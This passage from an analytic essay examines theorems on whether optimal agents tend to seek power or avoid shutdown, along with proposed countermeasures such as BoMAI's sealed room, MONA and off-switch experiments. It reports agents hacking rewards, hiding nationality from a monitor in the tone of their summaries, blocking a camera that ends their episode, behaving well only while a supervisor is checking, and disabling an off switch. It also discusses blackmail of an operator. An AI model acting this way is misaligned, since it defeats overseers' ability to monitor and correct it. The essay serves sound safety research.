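Turner's argument about encodings rules out one version of the trick, in which a designer switches the machine off and merely describes the result as a thousand states. This is the same mistake as saying that the ghost is 5 googolplex states. But Thorstad's designers could actually build Dreamland as a program that keeps running, shows the agent the current number of sheep, and lets it choose the next number. The encodings and dynamics would then put Dreamland into the MDP. In that case, Turner's remarks about the ghost commit him to the first answer, because he said that optimal policies would tend to go to the extra states if they were real.

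Dreamland would not necessarily make a good safety measure. The theorem counts goals for which the number of sheep may matter as much as anything else in the world. A chatbot that is rewarded for selling toasters, and gets the same low reward for every number of sheep, has no reason to enter Dreamland, however large it is. The model also leaves out anything that could disturb Dreamland. If people could switch off the computer that runs it, an agent whose goal was to contemplate 57 sheep forever might have reason to secure the power supply before going in.

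The second answer is a smaller concession than Thorstad suggests. The claim that the states in Dreamland are much alike belongs to the third of Turner's four steps, which concerns the goals one expects the agent to have. If every expected goal gives all of Dreamland the same reward, Dreamland is worth no more than the pit was, and its exit is again optimal about 24% of the time. The agent still tends to avoid that exit, provided the expected goals distinguish between the rooms.

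But this no longer counts permutations equally, since most permutations would give different numbers of sheep different rewards. It relies on a judgement that rewards are likely to depend on the room and unlikely to depend on the sheep, and the theorem doesn't supply that judgement. So Thorstad is right that the number of states behind an exit can't by itself show that an agent will avoid shutdown. The same judgement is needed to decide whether four logs that nobody reads should count as four endings or as one.

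## Does convergence return for simple goals or goals about the outside world?

Convergence returns for the logged chatbot if we count only reward functions that ignore the log. Such a function must give the same reward to the four endings with logs baa, bab, bba and bbb, because only the log distinguishes them, so they count as a single ending, "closed". The four endings whose logs begin with a stay separate, because the customer has read a different text in each. With independent uniform rewards for these five endings and γ = 1, a is optimal with probability 4/5, as it was without the log.

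With the log, there are 2⁸ = 256 goals that give each ending a reward of either 0 or 1. The only optimal first symbol is *a* for fifteen of them and *b* for another fifteen, and either symbol is optimal for the rest. Only 32 of the 256 goals don't depend on the log. These 32 include all fifteen goals that require *a* but only one that requires *b*, which gives 1 to "closed" and 0 to everything else.

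The earlier argument for a tie relied on a swap that changes the first symbol of every log. The goal that gives 1 to aab and 0 to everything else ignores the log, but the swap turns it into a goal that depends on the log, giving 1 only to the log bab. So a goal that favours a no longer has a partner that favours b in the set of goals that ignore the log.

Turner made the same point in his exchange with Ofer. Suppose optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown under some distribution of goals. If a modeller adds a log and keeps the same goals, the agents will avoid shutdown exactly as often as before. But keeping those goals is a strong assumption in the larger model, because none of them depends on the log. If the modeller instead draws a separate reward for every combination of world and log, the tendency disappears.

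### Ofer's case for simple goals

Ofer didn't think a uniform draw over all reward functions was relevant to real AI systems, so he proposed weighting each reward function by the probability that we will encounter an AI that pursues it. He also proposed interpreting Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" according to those weights.

Ofer thought these weights should involve a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. In the usual version, a goal's weight is roughly 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

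Ofer's example, the total amount the customer pays, is easy to state. It depends on the customer's money, not on the exact words that led her to pay or on a log that nobody reads. By contrast, a reward function drawn at random from all those possible in a logged world gives an unrelated number to each combination of world and log, so its shortest description is usually about as long as a list of all those numbers.

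Turner did not object to changing the weights. POWER and optimality probability both take a distribution over reward functions as an input, so they can be used with a simplicity prior. But he thought Ofer still had to show what would follow. In a regular tree, every distribution that favours one string has a mirror image that favours another string equally strongly. Anyone who claims that optimal agents tend to take over the world's computers therefore has to show it for a particular distribution.

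Turner also doubted that simplicity would favour goals about the world over goals about the log, since many simple goals refer to actions. "Give 1 if the log reads bab" is shorter than most goals about money because it doesn't have to describe money. Ofer replied that such goals are rare among all the goals that depend on the log. A reward function needs at least 2ⁿ bits to give an unrelated number to each sequence of n choices between two symbols. That is eight bits for the chatbot that writes three symbols and more than a million for one that writes 20.

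Ofer was right about the bits, but this doesn't answer Turner's doubt. Under a simplicity prior, very long goals have little weight, however many there are. The answer therefore depends on how much weight short goals about the log have compared with short goals about the world.

Even if short goals about the log have a lot of weight, they needn't favour b. "As many a's in the log as possible" is no longer than the same goal for b's. Suppose that goals about the log have a share w of the weight and are evenly split between a and b, while all other goals favour a four times in five. Then a is optimal with probability 4/5 − 0.3w, which is 65% if half the weight is on the log. In this case, goals about the log weaken the tendency, but they only remove it if they have all the weight. (The four in five is an assumption too, because simple goals about the world need not behave like independent random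 draws.)

Turner wrote that we should still expect to find instrumental convergence empirically, because the goals people might want to give an agent are "generally very structured". He suggested that a simplicity prior might capture this as a first approximation. He denied only that convergence exists for most unstructured distributions in the logged model. His concession applied to environments where agents would avoid shutdown if there were no log. He had said earlier that he still didn't expect convergence under a simplicity prior for Ofer's chatbot, which nothing can silence.

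### When the goal concerns deliveries

Restricting the goals can create a tendency even in the original chatbot, which always writes three symbols. Suppose the customer connects it to a shop's ordering system if it writes *a* first, and its next two symbols then determine which of four products the shop delivers. If it writes *b* first, she doesn't connect it, and its next two symbols only appear on her screen.

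All eight transcripts still lead to different states, so if goals can depend on the full transcript, a and b are equally likely to be optimal. But if goals depend only on what the shop delivers, there are five outcomes. Four are products, which the chatbot can get only by writing a first, and the fifth is no delivery. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, a is optimal with probability 4/5.

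Whether an agent has fixed influence therefore depends on what its goals are about. After b, the chatbot's symbols still change the text on the screen but no longer affect deliveries. So an agent may lose influence over everything ordinary goals are about, even if no one can silence it.

This is one way Ofer could be right about his earth-sized environment. Some strings might give the agent control over computers, which might let later strings have much larger effects on money, factories and people. Most goals about those things could then favour the strings that gain control. But this has to be shown for that particular environment. If b connected the chatbot to a different shop with four products of its own, and a delivery from one shop ruled out a delivery from the other, the two symbols would be tied again.

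Turner's argument that the environment is equivalent to filling slots with strings still holds, but its conclusion seems less absurd when goals are restricted. The goals about deliveries translate into goals about slots that give every row beginning with b the same reward, and most of these goals favour putting a in the first slot. Such goals would be strange to give an agent, but the agent's resulting behaviour would not be absurd.

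### What the agent sees and what it does

Turner later showed that his theorems don't require an MDP. They apply whenever an agent chooses among finitely many lotteries over outcomes to maximise expected utility. An outcome can be a state or everything the agent sees from beginning to end, which Turner calls an observation history.

His example is the pixel-flipping agent, here with a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels and 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", meaning its later actions don't affect what it sees, so only one observation history is possible. If it flips the second pixel first, it has 10,000 choices at each of the remaining 49 steps, which lead to 10¹⁹⁶ different histories.

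By Turner's scaling law, if a larger set of outcomes contains N separate copies of a smaller one, at least N/(N + 1) of the permuted versions of any utility function favour the larger set or are indifferent.

The proof is simple for the closed conversation without a log. If a goal gives its highest reward to "closed", we can swap that reward with the reward of aaa, aab, aba or abb. The four possible swaps give four new goals that favour a. These differ because each has its highest reward in a different place. The same swap also turns different original goals into different new goals, because we can undo it. Each orbit therefore contains at least four goals that favour a for every goal that favours b.

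The bound also applies when an action limits the agent without killing it. In the version with ten pixels and five steps left, the larger set contains 100,000/32 = 3,125 separate copies of the smaller one. At least 3,125 of every 3,126 versions of a utility function therefore favour keeping the other pixels available or are indifferent. In his thesis, Turner describes a general pattern in which a larger share of goals lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

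Beal and Smith found a related effect in chess programs that look several moves ahead but give the positions they reach random values. Programs that searched further ahead consistently beat those that searched less far. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain one with a very high random value, so the deeper search tended to choose moves that left its pieces more mobile, which is useful in real chess.

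The tendency disappears if utility can also depend on what the agent did. After the fatal flip, the agent sees the same images whatever it does, but it can still choose any of 10,000 actions at each step. If each sequence of actions counts as a different outcome, the two first moves each lead to 10¹⁹⁶ outcomes, so neither is favored, as with the logged chatbot's first symbols. Turner concluded that optimal agents with random goals of this kind would tend to look like they were twitching at random.

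Turner also compared these goals with ordinary rewards for states, using an image with only four pixels and the same 50 steps:

| What the goal can depend on | Outcomes after the fatal flip | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 | Versions of any goal that favour pixel 2 or are indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images and actions | About 3 × 10²⁹ | About 3 × 10²⁹ | No majority for either move |
| All images | 1 | About 3 × 10²⁹ | All but about one in 3 × 10²⁹ |
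| Rewards for states, at γ = 1 | 1 | 16 | At least 16/17 |

Rewards for states give a weaker bound because, at γ = 1, only the last image matters, and there are far fewer last images than sequences of images. Turner's figure of 16 includes every possible four-pixel image. If the agent has to flip a pixel at every step, each flip changes whether the number of white pixels is odd or even, so only eight of these images can be the last one, and the bound is 8/9.

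Turner's results also qualify Ofer's argument about reversible physics. Reversibility isn't enough to remove convergence if the agent sees only part of the world, because many sequences of actions can then look the same to the agent, and any goal about what it sees ranks them equally.

Turner and Tadepalli applied this kind of reasoning to agents that don't see the whole state and don't choose optimally. They found that many ways of making decisions are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a parameter, such as the goal, can redirect the agent towards other outcomes. They proved that retargetability is sufficient for power-seeking tendencies, even without optimal choice, but someone still has to decide which parameters to count.

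### Shah's twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had earlier argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. He was responding to coherence arguments, which hold that a rational agent will act as if it maximised expected utility, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can suffer a guaranteed loss. For example, an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples might pay a penny for each trade and end up with the fruit it started with.

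Shah pointed out that this places no limit on behaviour if utility can depend on histories of actions. For any policy, we can define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function defined by its own twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends this to every object in the universe. Each object maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever its behaviour actually causes and 0 to anything else, so even a stone counts as an optimal agent by that standard.

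Shah's construction shows that every behaviour maximises at least one utility function over action histories. Turner's swap shows that no first action is optimal for more of these functions than any other. So if we know only that an agent maximises some function of this kind, we have no reason to expect it to seek power.

The details of the utility function matter, however. One commenter noted that if an agent earns 1 for every correct action, it may depart from the policy once to earn more later. He suggested giving it 0 at every step after its first departure. Shah replied that he had assumed an endless series of steps, for which either version works.

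Turner's tie for action histories depends on the histories continuing after the agent's "death", as they do in the pixel example. Suppose instead that the chatbot's log stops when the conversation closes, and its goal is to record as many b's as possible. Writing b straight away earns one point, while writing abb earns two. Although this goal concerns only the chatbot's own keystrokes, it favours keeping the conversation open.

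*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that maximising some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed, but argues that if it is a good idea for us to model something as a utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to us. This seems to make simplicity matter again. The twitching robot's utility function is just a copy of its policy, so it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the policy. A short utility function that predicts a lot of complicated behaviour is much more useful.

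Others, including AI Impacts in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, have argued that there is still some pressure towards goals. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that training which grades later outcomes would remove a preference for going round in circles. Another commenter replied that this assumes the agent cares about outcomes, a premise that coherence arguments lack. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents, but he doesn't think the theorems about expected utility show this.

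### Rewards built from a few features

In a later post on realistic objectives, Turner acknowledged that his theorems count many reward functions that nobody would write. People reward a program for eating dots in Pac-Man or scoring a touchdown in football. Permuting the rewards across all the states of such a game usually produces a long list of unrelated numbers.

Turner therefore considered rewards that depend on a few features of a state. In one small environment, the agent can go left or right. It can end up on a triangle or an unmarked square if it goes left, and on a circle, a star or an unmarked square if it goes right. Each shape has a weight, and an unmarked square is worth 0. For any three weights, at least two thirds of the ways of assigning them to the shapes make going right optimal, because two of the three shapes are there. When he counted rewards for individual squares instead,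 his theorem guaranteed only that going right is optimal for at least half of the assignments.

Turner showed that a tendency holds within a restricted set of goals if, for every goal in the set that favours the smaller branch, the swaps used in the proof produce other goals in the set. The set of goals that ignore the chatbot's log meets this condition. If such a goal favours "closed", swapping the rewards for "closed" and aaa produces another goal that ignores the log.

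Some features weaken or remove the tendency. If a reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, neither outcome is favored more often than the other, however many things a living agent could do. When features are quantities, exchanging their weights may not change which action is best. In another of Turner's examples, the features are an agent's two coordinates. The agent can reach (−1, 0) or (−1, −1) by going left, and (1, 0) or (1, 1) by going right. If both coordinates have a weight of −1, the agent should go left, and it should still go left after the weights are exchanged.

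Ofer's payment goal has this problem too, because it has only one feature, so there is no other feature to swap it with. If a takeover leads to the largest payments, an agent that wants more payments should attempt it, but an agent that wants as few as possible may only need to be rude to the customer. The theorem gives no reason to expect a positive weight on payments, so we have to rely on what businesses want from salespeople to conclude that the first kind of agent is more common.

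A goal with a negative weight may still favour some kinds of power. Turner discussed the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward based on a player's final resources. He thought that negative weights wouldn't favour power-seeking, because the agent could spend what it has. A commenter objected that a player with a large stockpile might build more infrastructure to spend it faster, and might attack its opponent to prevent interference. Turner agreed that this could happen in other conceivable games, but not in StarCraft II as people play it, where players start with few resources.

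*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) counts only the goals that are consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumes that the agent has learned one of them. It proves that, in its setting, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation.

Even then, the result can depend on which outcomes can have different rewards. Suppose training has fixed the rewards for the chatbot's four endings after a, with a maximum of 0.9, but the chatbot has never closed a conversation. If the reward for "closed" is an unknown number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, closing is optimal with probability 10% at γ = 1. If the log continues and goals may depend on it, there are four unknown rewards after b, and the probability rises to 34%.

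### What a simplicity prior has been shown to imply

Turner proved a lower bound on how much weight a simplicity prior gives to power-seeking goals. It applies to MDPs that meet the conditions of Proposition 6.9 or Theorem 6.13. Let S be the set of computable reward functions for which seeking power is strictly optimal, and let N be the set of those that favour a particular action that doesn't seek power. Then

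P(S) ≥ 2^−(K(φ) + c) × P(N)

Here φ is the swap that turns goals in N into goals in S, K(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and c is a small allowance for the code that joins the programs. The proof takes a program for a goal in N and adds instructions to swap the rewards. The new program computes a goal in S and is only K(φ) + c bits longer.

This rules out the possibility that simple goals almost never favour seeking power, provided the swap is itself simple. But the guarantee is weak. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, power-seeking goals have at least about a millionth of the weight of the others. Turner first claimed that the number of extra bits didn't depend on the environment, then corrected this. A program that searches for a suitable swap needs a description of the environment, so the bound weakens as the environment gets more complex.

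Shah suggested that the large numbers in the scaling law might help, because each goal that doesn't seek power has N partners that do. Shah withdrew the claim after a commenter pointed out that a program also has to specify which of the N swaps to use, which takes about log₂ N bits. Each partner then has about 1/N of the original goal's weight, so all N together have about the same weight as the original. In the large pixel example, specifying one of the 10¹⁹⁶ histories takes about 651 bits. The program also has to describe the environment, which reduces the guaranteed weight further.

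Turner expected the true weight of power-seeking goals to be at least several orders of magnitude higher than his bound, because some of the swaps probably have short programs and there are other ways to write power-seeking goals. He didn't prove this, and the bound doesn't establish that a simplicity prior gives power-seeking goals more than half of the weight.

For the original three-symbol chatbot, the same reasoning limits how far simple goals can favour either first symbol. If the state is text, the swap has a very short description because it only changes the first letter. It also works in both directions, so neither the goals that favour a nor those that favour b can outweigh the other group by more than a fixed factor.

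In Ofer's earth-sized environment, a program that performs the corresponding swap must compute where every atom would have been if the agent had begun with a different string. It needs the laws of physics and a description of the starting state, so it could be extremely long. If it is, the bound is almost useless, and simple goals could strongly favour some strings over others.

Turner's comparison with a row of slots doesn't refute Ofer's claim about simple goals either, because translating Ofer's world into slots preserves the number of goals that favour each string but not how simple those goals are. "The amount the customer pays" may be a fairly short description in a world that contains money, but describing the same goal in terms of strings in slots requires a simulation of the customer. Neither Ofer nor Turner worked out which strings simple goals would favour.

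## Can designers build an agent for which seeking outside power is useless?

In theory, designers can make outside power useless to an agent by giving it all its reward before its actions can affect the outside world. Any power it gains then comes too late to increase its reward, however capable it is and however many texts it can choose from. The argument holds regardless of which goals are common, because the designers decide what the agent's reward can depend on.

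### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent of this kind, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. A new episode begins only when an operator starts one, which locks the door again.

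BoMAI chooses its texts to maximise its total reward in the current episode. If a text persuaded the operator to start a company that buys up the world's computers, the episode would be over by the time he left, so nothing the company did could change BoMAI's rewards. Even if BoMAI knew how to take over the world, it would gain no reward by doing so. Cohen and colleagues therefore present it as an exception to instrumental convergence.

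The room only delays the effects of BoMAI's texts on the outside world, because the operator remembers what he has read when he leaves and may act on it. BoMAI's influence therefore isn't fixed, since one text might make its later texts far more effective. But none of the rewards BoMAI is trying to maximise depend on such a gain in influence.

Power inside the room is still useful to BoMAI. Opening the door cuts off its reward, so if the operator leaves 40 steps into a 100-step episode, BoMAI can lose up to 60 points. It therefore has reason to keep him there. It also has reason to convince him that its answers are good, whether or not they are. Cohen and colleagues think people can cope with this by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its last proposal.

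They worry more about blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. But BoMAI would need the operator's help to carry out the threat, and he could defeat it by doing nothing once he left the room. This defence is weaker against bad advice, because the operator may follow it willingly. Although BoMAI has no reason to add a harmful step to a plan, it also has no reason to leave one out if the plan is equally convincing with it.

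### What the theorem assumes

BoMAI has to learn that outside power is useless to it. It considers a vast range of world-models, programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards, and plans with the one it finds most probable. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the texts so that BoMAI can learn from the results. The probability that the mentor chooses falls towards zero over time, and BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be.

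A dangerous model of the agent's reward can fit the evidence as well as a harmless one. In the harmless model, the reward is the number the operator types, while in the dangerous one it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the dangerous model might try to persuade the operator to start a process in the outside world that would later change the stored number.

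Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models that use a lot of memory during an episode. A model has only ℓ cells of memory for working out replies and rewards. Between episodes it has unlimited memory but can't output rewards. Its initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. At β = ½, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight about a thousandfold.

The penalty should favour the harmless model, in which rewards depend only on what happens in the room, because that model can wait until the episode is over to simulate the outside world. If rewards instead depend on events after the operator leaves, the model must compute those events before it outputs the rewards, and that computation has to fit within the limited memory.

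They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. Theorem 5 then states:

P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI's model is always benign) → 1 as β → 0

The theorem assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among those BoMAI considers, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which states that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model. In the proof, BoMAI's model becomes as accurate as we like about what happens under its own behaviour. With a harsh enough penalty on memory use, the model probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The assumption then implies that the model is benign.

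The argument depends most on the Space Requirements Assumption, because without it the agent could have an accurate, compact model and still care about the memory cell. Modelling the room and the world plausibly takes more memory than modelling the room alone. But an almost accurate model could save memory by leaving out details of the room that rarely matter, and use a little of it for a crude rule about what certain texts lead to outside. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence from a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments. This evidence is weak because it compares different environments rather than rival models of the same room.

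The theorem also does not specify a time by which BoMAI becomes harmless. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn that rewards stop when the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) repeats this argument and concedes that it is informal. Nobody could run BoMAI anyway, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

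### The narrow channel and the short horizon

BoMAI combines a narrow channel, the text the operator reads, with a short horizon, the end of the episode. Neither is enough by itself.

Suppose we keep the room but let the agent maximise its reward over many episodes. Honest work earns it 70 points per episode. It could instead spend half of one episode persuading the operator to alter the reward software after he leaves, which would earn it 35 points in that episode and 100 in every later one. Honest work earns more over one episode (70 points against 35) and over two (140 against 135), but persuasion earns more over three (235 against 210). Confining the agent to the room doesn't prevent this, because the operator can change its later rewards from outside.

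According to Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom had similar worries about oracles, machines that only answer questions. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or simplify the world so that its answers come out right. BoMAI's horizon removes the reason to simplify the world, because the benefit would come in a later episode, but BoMAI still has a reason to steer the operator towards easy questions in the current one.

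Suppose we keep the 100-step horizon but connect the agent to the internet. At step 10, it could break into the server that records its rewards and then collect the maximum reward for the next 90 steps. Without the room, the horizon has to be shorter than the time the agent needs to gain outside influence and benefit from it.

The safest horizon by this standard is a single step. In the closed conversation, where writing *b* first ends the chatbot's influence, a patient chatbot with random rewards writes *a* first four times in five. At γ = 0, it compares only the two possible next states, *a* and "closed", so it writes *a* first half the time and has no general reason to avoid the cut-off. But it also can't plan, which makes it useless for most of the work people want from an agent.

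### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a way for short-sighted agents to do useful long-term work. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

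MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high rewards through a series of actions that its designers would not want. The MONA paper proves that, at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which it had to run against its own tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had kept back. MONA used the same rewards and produced lower measured reward but better code.

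In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based only on the rewritten text. In the data the researchers built, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. It scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality, and the monitor almost never detected this. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

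The third experiment is the most relevant to the questions about power. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. If the agent first obstructs the camera's view, it can deliver two. The camera is effectively a cut-off that the agent can disable. With the published limit of 50 steps, the extra steps reduce the reward by less than 0.5, so disabling the camera always earns the agent more.

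*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final figures from the released data for a version with a neural network. The ordinary agent hacked its reward 91.5% of the time and did what its designers intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent's rates were 0% and 99.9%. However, its approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which real overseers won't have. When Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the agent's horizon in this environment, it learned to block the camera. The agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task well when they added noise to the approval.

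The source of the approval matters as much as the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of acting optimally from then on, MONA produces a policy that is optimal in the original MDP. Such an agent considers only one step but behaves like a far-sighted agent, so it would avoid a cut-off wherever Turner proves that most optimal agents do. MONA removes that behaviour only if the overseer doesn't approve of it.

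They found a similar effect in the loan experiment. When the approval came from letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision, the agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen model. Heath tried replacing the ideal overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have learned to do much.

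MONA can't prevent reward hacking that takes only a single step. The code-writing model could still copy the expected test results into its program, and an agent could still win approval with one misleading message. Farquhar and colleagues also stress that a model may pursue a goal even if its training gave it no incentive to do so.

### Agents that don't notice the off switch

An agent may also fail to seek power because its learning algorithm ignores what people do to stop it. In an MDP, the action the policy chooses is always the action that happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, added a rule for overriding it:

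P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π

The result, called a modified-action MDP, can represent a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions or a robot with a damaged motor. An ordinary MDP can also represent some overrides, by changing what an action does in a given state. But it can't represent a supervisor who examines how the agent would behave in other states, because that override depends on the agent's whole policy.

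They compared four algorithms, which all aim at the same optimal policy when nobody overrides anything:

- Q-learning values an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the agent will take the action its policy chooses next.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happens next, after any override.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most.

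Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for a world without overrides, even though they train in a world with them. Empirical Sarsa doesn't always converge, but when it does, its policy accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. Evolution strategies take every override into account.

To test this, Langlois and Everitt let an agent choose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3. In 10% of cases, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose.

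They also used two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the simulation task:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
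|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An agent that always chose reality and completed the task honestly would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies beat this by behaving well only when the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt think Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their failed attempts show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

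The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored interference from either one. Designers can sometimes get an agent that leaves the switch alone and avoids the whisky. If they record the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the world and learns not to drink. The off-switch result for Virtual Sarsa is less certain, because the algorithm's probability of disabling the switch rose late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to unstable learning.

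To be harmless, BoMAI has to learn the truth about its room, whereas these Q-learning agents leave the switch alone because they never learn what it does to their plans. That protection would disappear if designers replaced Q-learning with an algorithm that simply maximised reward.

### Rich actions and the pressure to remove limits

In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards would probably try to take control of how it gets them. One of their premises is that an agent with a "rich enough action space" can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.

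If this premise is true, a short list of actions offers little protection. The premise doesn't refute the sealed-room argument, which already assumes that BoMAI can print almost anything and relies on the effects coming too late to affect its reward. But it makes the seal more doubtful, because Cohen and colleagues designed the room to block every known way for information to get out, and a very capable agent might find an unknown one. The premise is also a problem for MONA if a single step can contain a long program or a very persuasive letter. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm, but they don't know how short that would have to be for a strongly superhuman system.

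In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern objects that people won't keep such limits in place. A tool AI only provides information and leaves people to act on it, as a navigation app suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it. Gwern argues that AIs that act on their own will beat tools commercially. If a human check takes half the time of each trading decision, faster software can at most double the speed, so firms have a strong reason to drop the check. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page by If Anyone Builds It, likewise attributes the push towards more agentic systems to business sense and user demand.

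Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because choosing actions helps with learning. A system can learn faster if it picks which examples to study, how long to think about them and which experiments to run. AlphaGo first learned to predict human Go moves, but it needed to play against itself to become superhuman. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool looking for the best plan within its user's resources may count itself as one of those resources. BoMAI might print such a plan if the operator would reward it for doing so, although it would gain nothing if he carried the plan out.

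The argument about intelligence is weaker against BoMAI, which is already an agent and can ask the operator questions and learn from his replies. The commercial argument is stronger, because few businesses would want to lock an employee in a room with a computer that can't look anything up. MONA has a drawback too. Farquhar and colleagues think it would have had great difficulty finding AlphaGo's move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder, because an overseer would have seen no reason to approve of it.

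Gwern gives a short proof that agents should do at least as well as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so having the option to act can't hurt, provided the agent has enough data to learn when to use it. The proof is right about whatever the training measures. But in the test-writing experiment, the agent with more freedom to plan got a higher measured reward than the agent trained with MONA and wrote worse code. A company that saw only the measured reward would choose the agent with more freedom, but if it could test the code properly, it would choose the MONA agent.

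## Does a result about most goals predict what a particular agent will do?

A result about most goals predicts what a particular agent will do only if that agent is likely to have a typical goal. Turner and colleagues' count gives every permutation of a reward function equal weight, however rarely designers would specify it. For the chatbot that closes its conversation for good if it writes b first, the count favours a by four to one at γ = 1. But if every company that uses the chatbot rewards it for ending conversations quickly, every copy will write b, and the count will still favour a by four to one.

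### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad objects that the theorems are also about the wrong behaviour. The argument for existential risk needs agents that would permanently disempower humanity, whereas Turner and colleagues proved a result about avoiding shutdown. Thorstad calls this premise shifting. He thinks shutdown avoidance belongs later in the argument, where it answers the objection that people could switch off a machine that tried to disempower them, but doesn't show that any machine would try.

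In the closed conversation example, most goals favour keeping the customer talking, but we can't predict from the number of such goals what the chatbot will do to her afterwards, and one of the four endings may be a polite goodbye.

Turner and colleagues suggest a connection when they conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad considers two ways to support this conjecture. An agent might take resources to keep its options open, but it can value its options without being willing to cause a catastrophe to preserve them. Or the agent might seek POWER, but POWER only measures how well an agent can achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales.

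One agent can have power without reducing another's. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they will all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests. Each friend then has complete power over the pizza. Tarsney expects one agent's power to at least partly limit another's when they want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves it to later work to identify the conditions for this.

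Thorstad is right about what the theorems prove, but a machine that resists being switched off would be a serious problem for its owners even if staying on were its only goal.

### One agent has one set of values

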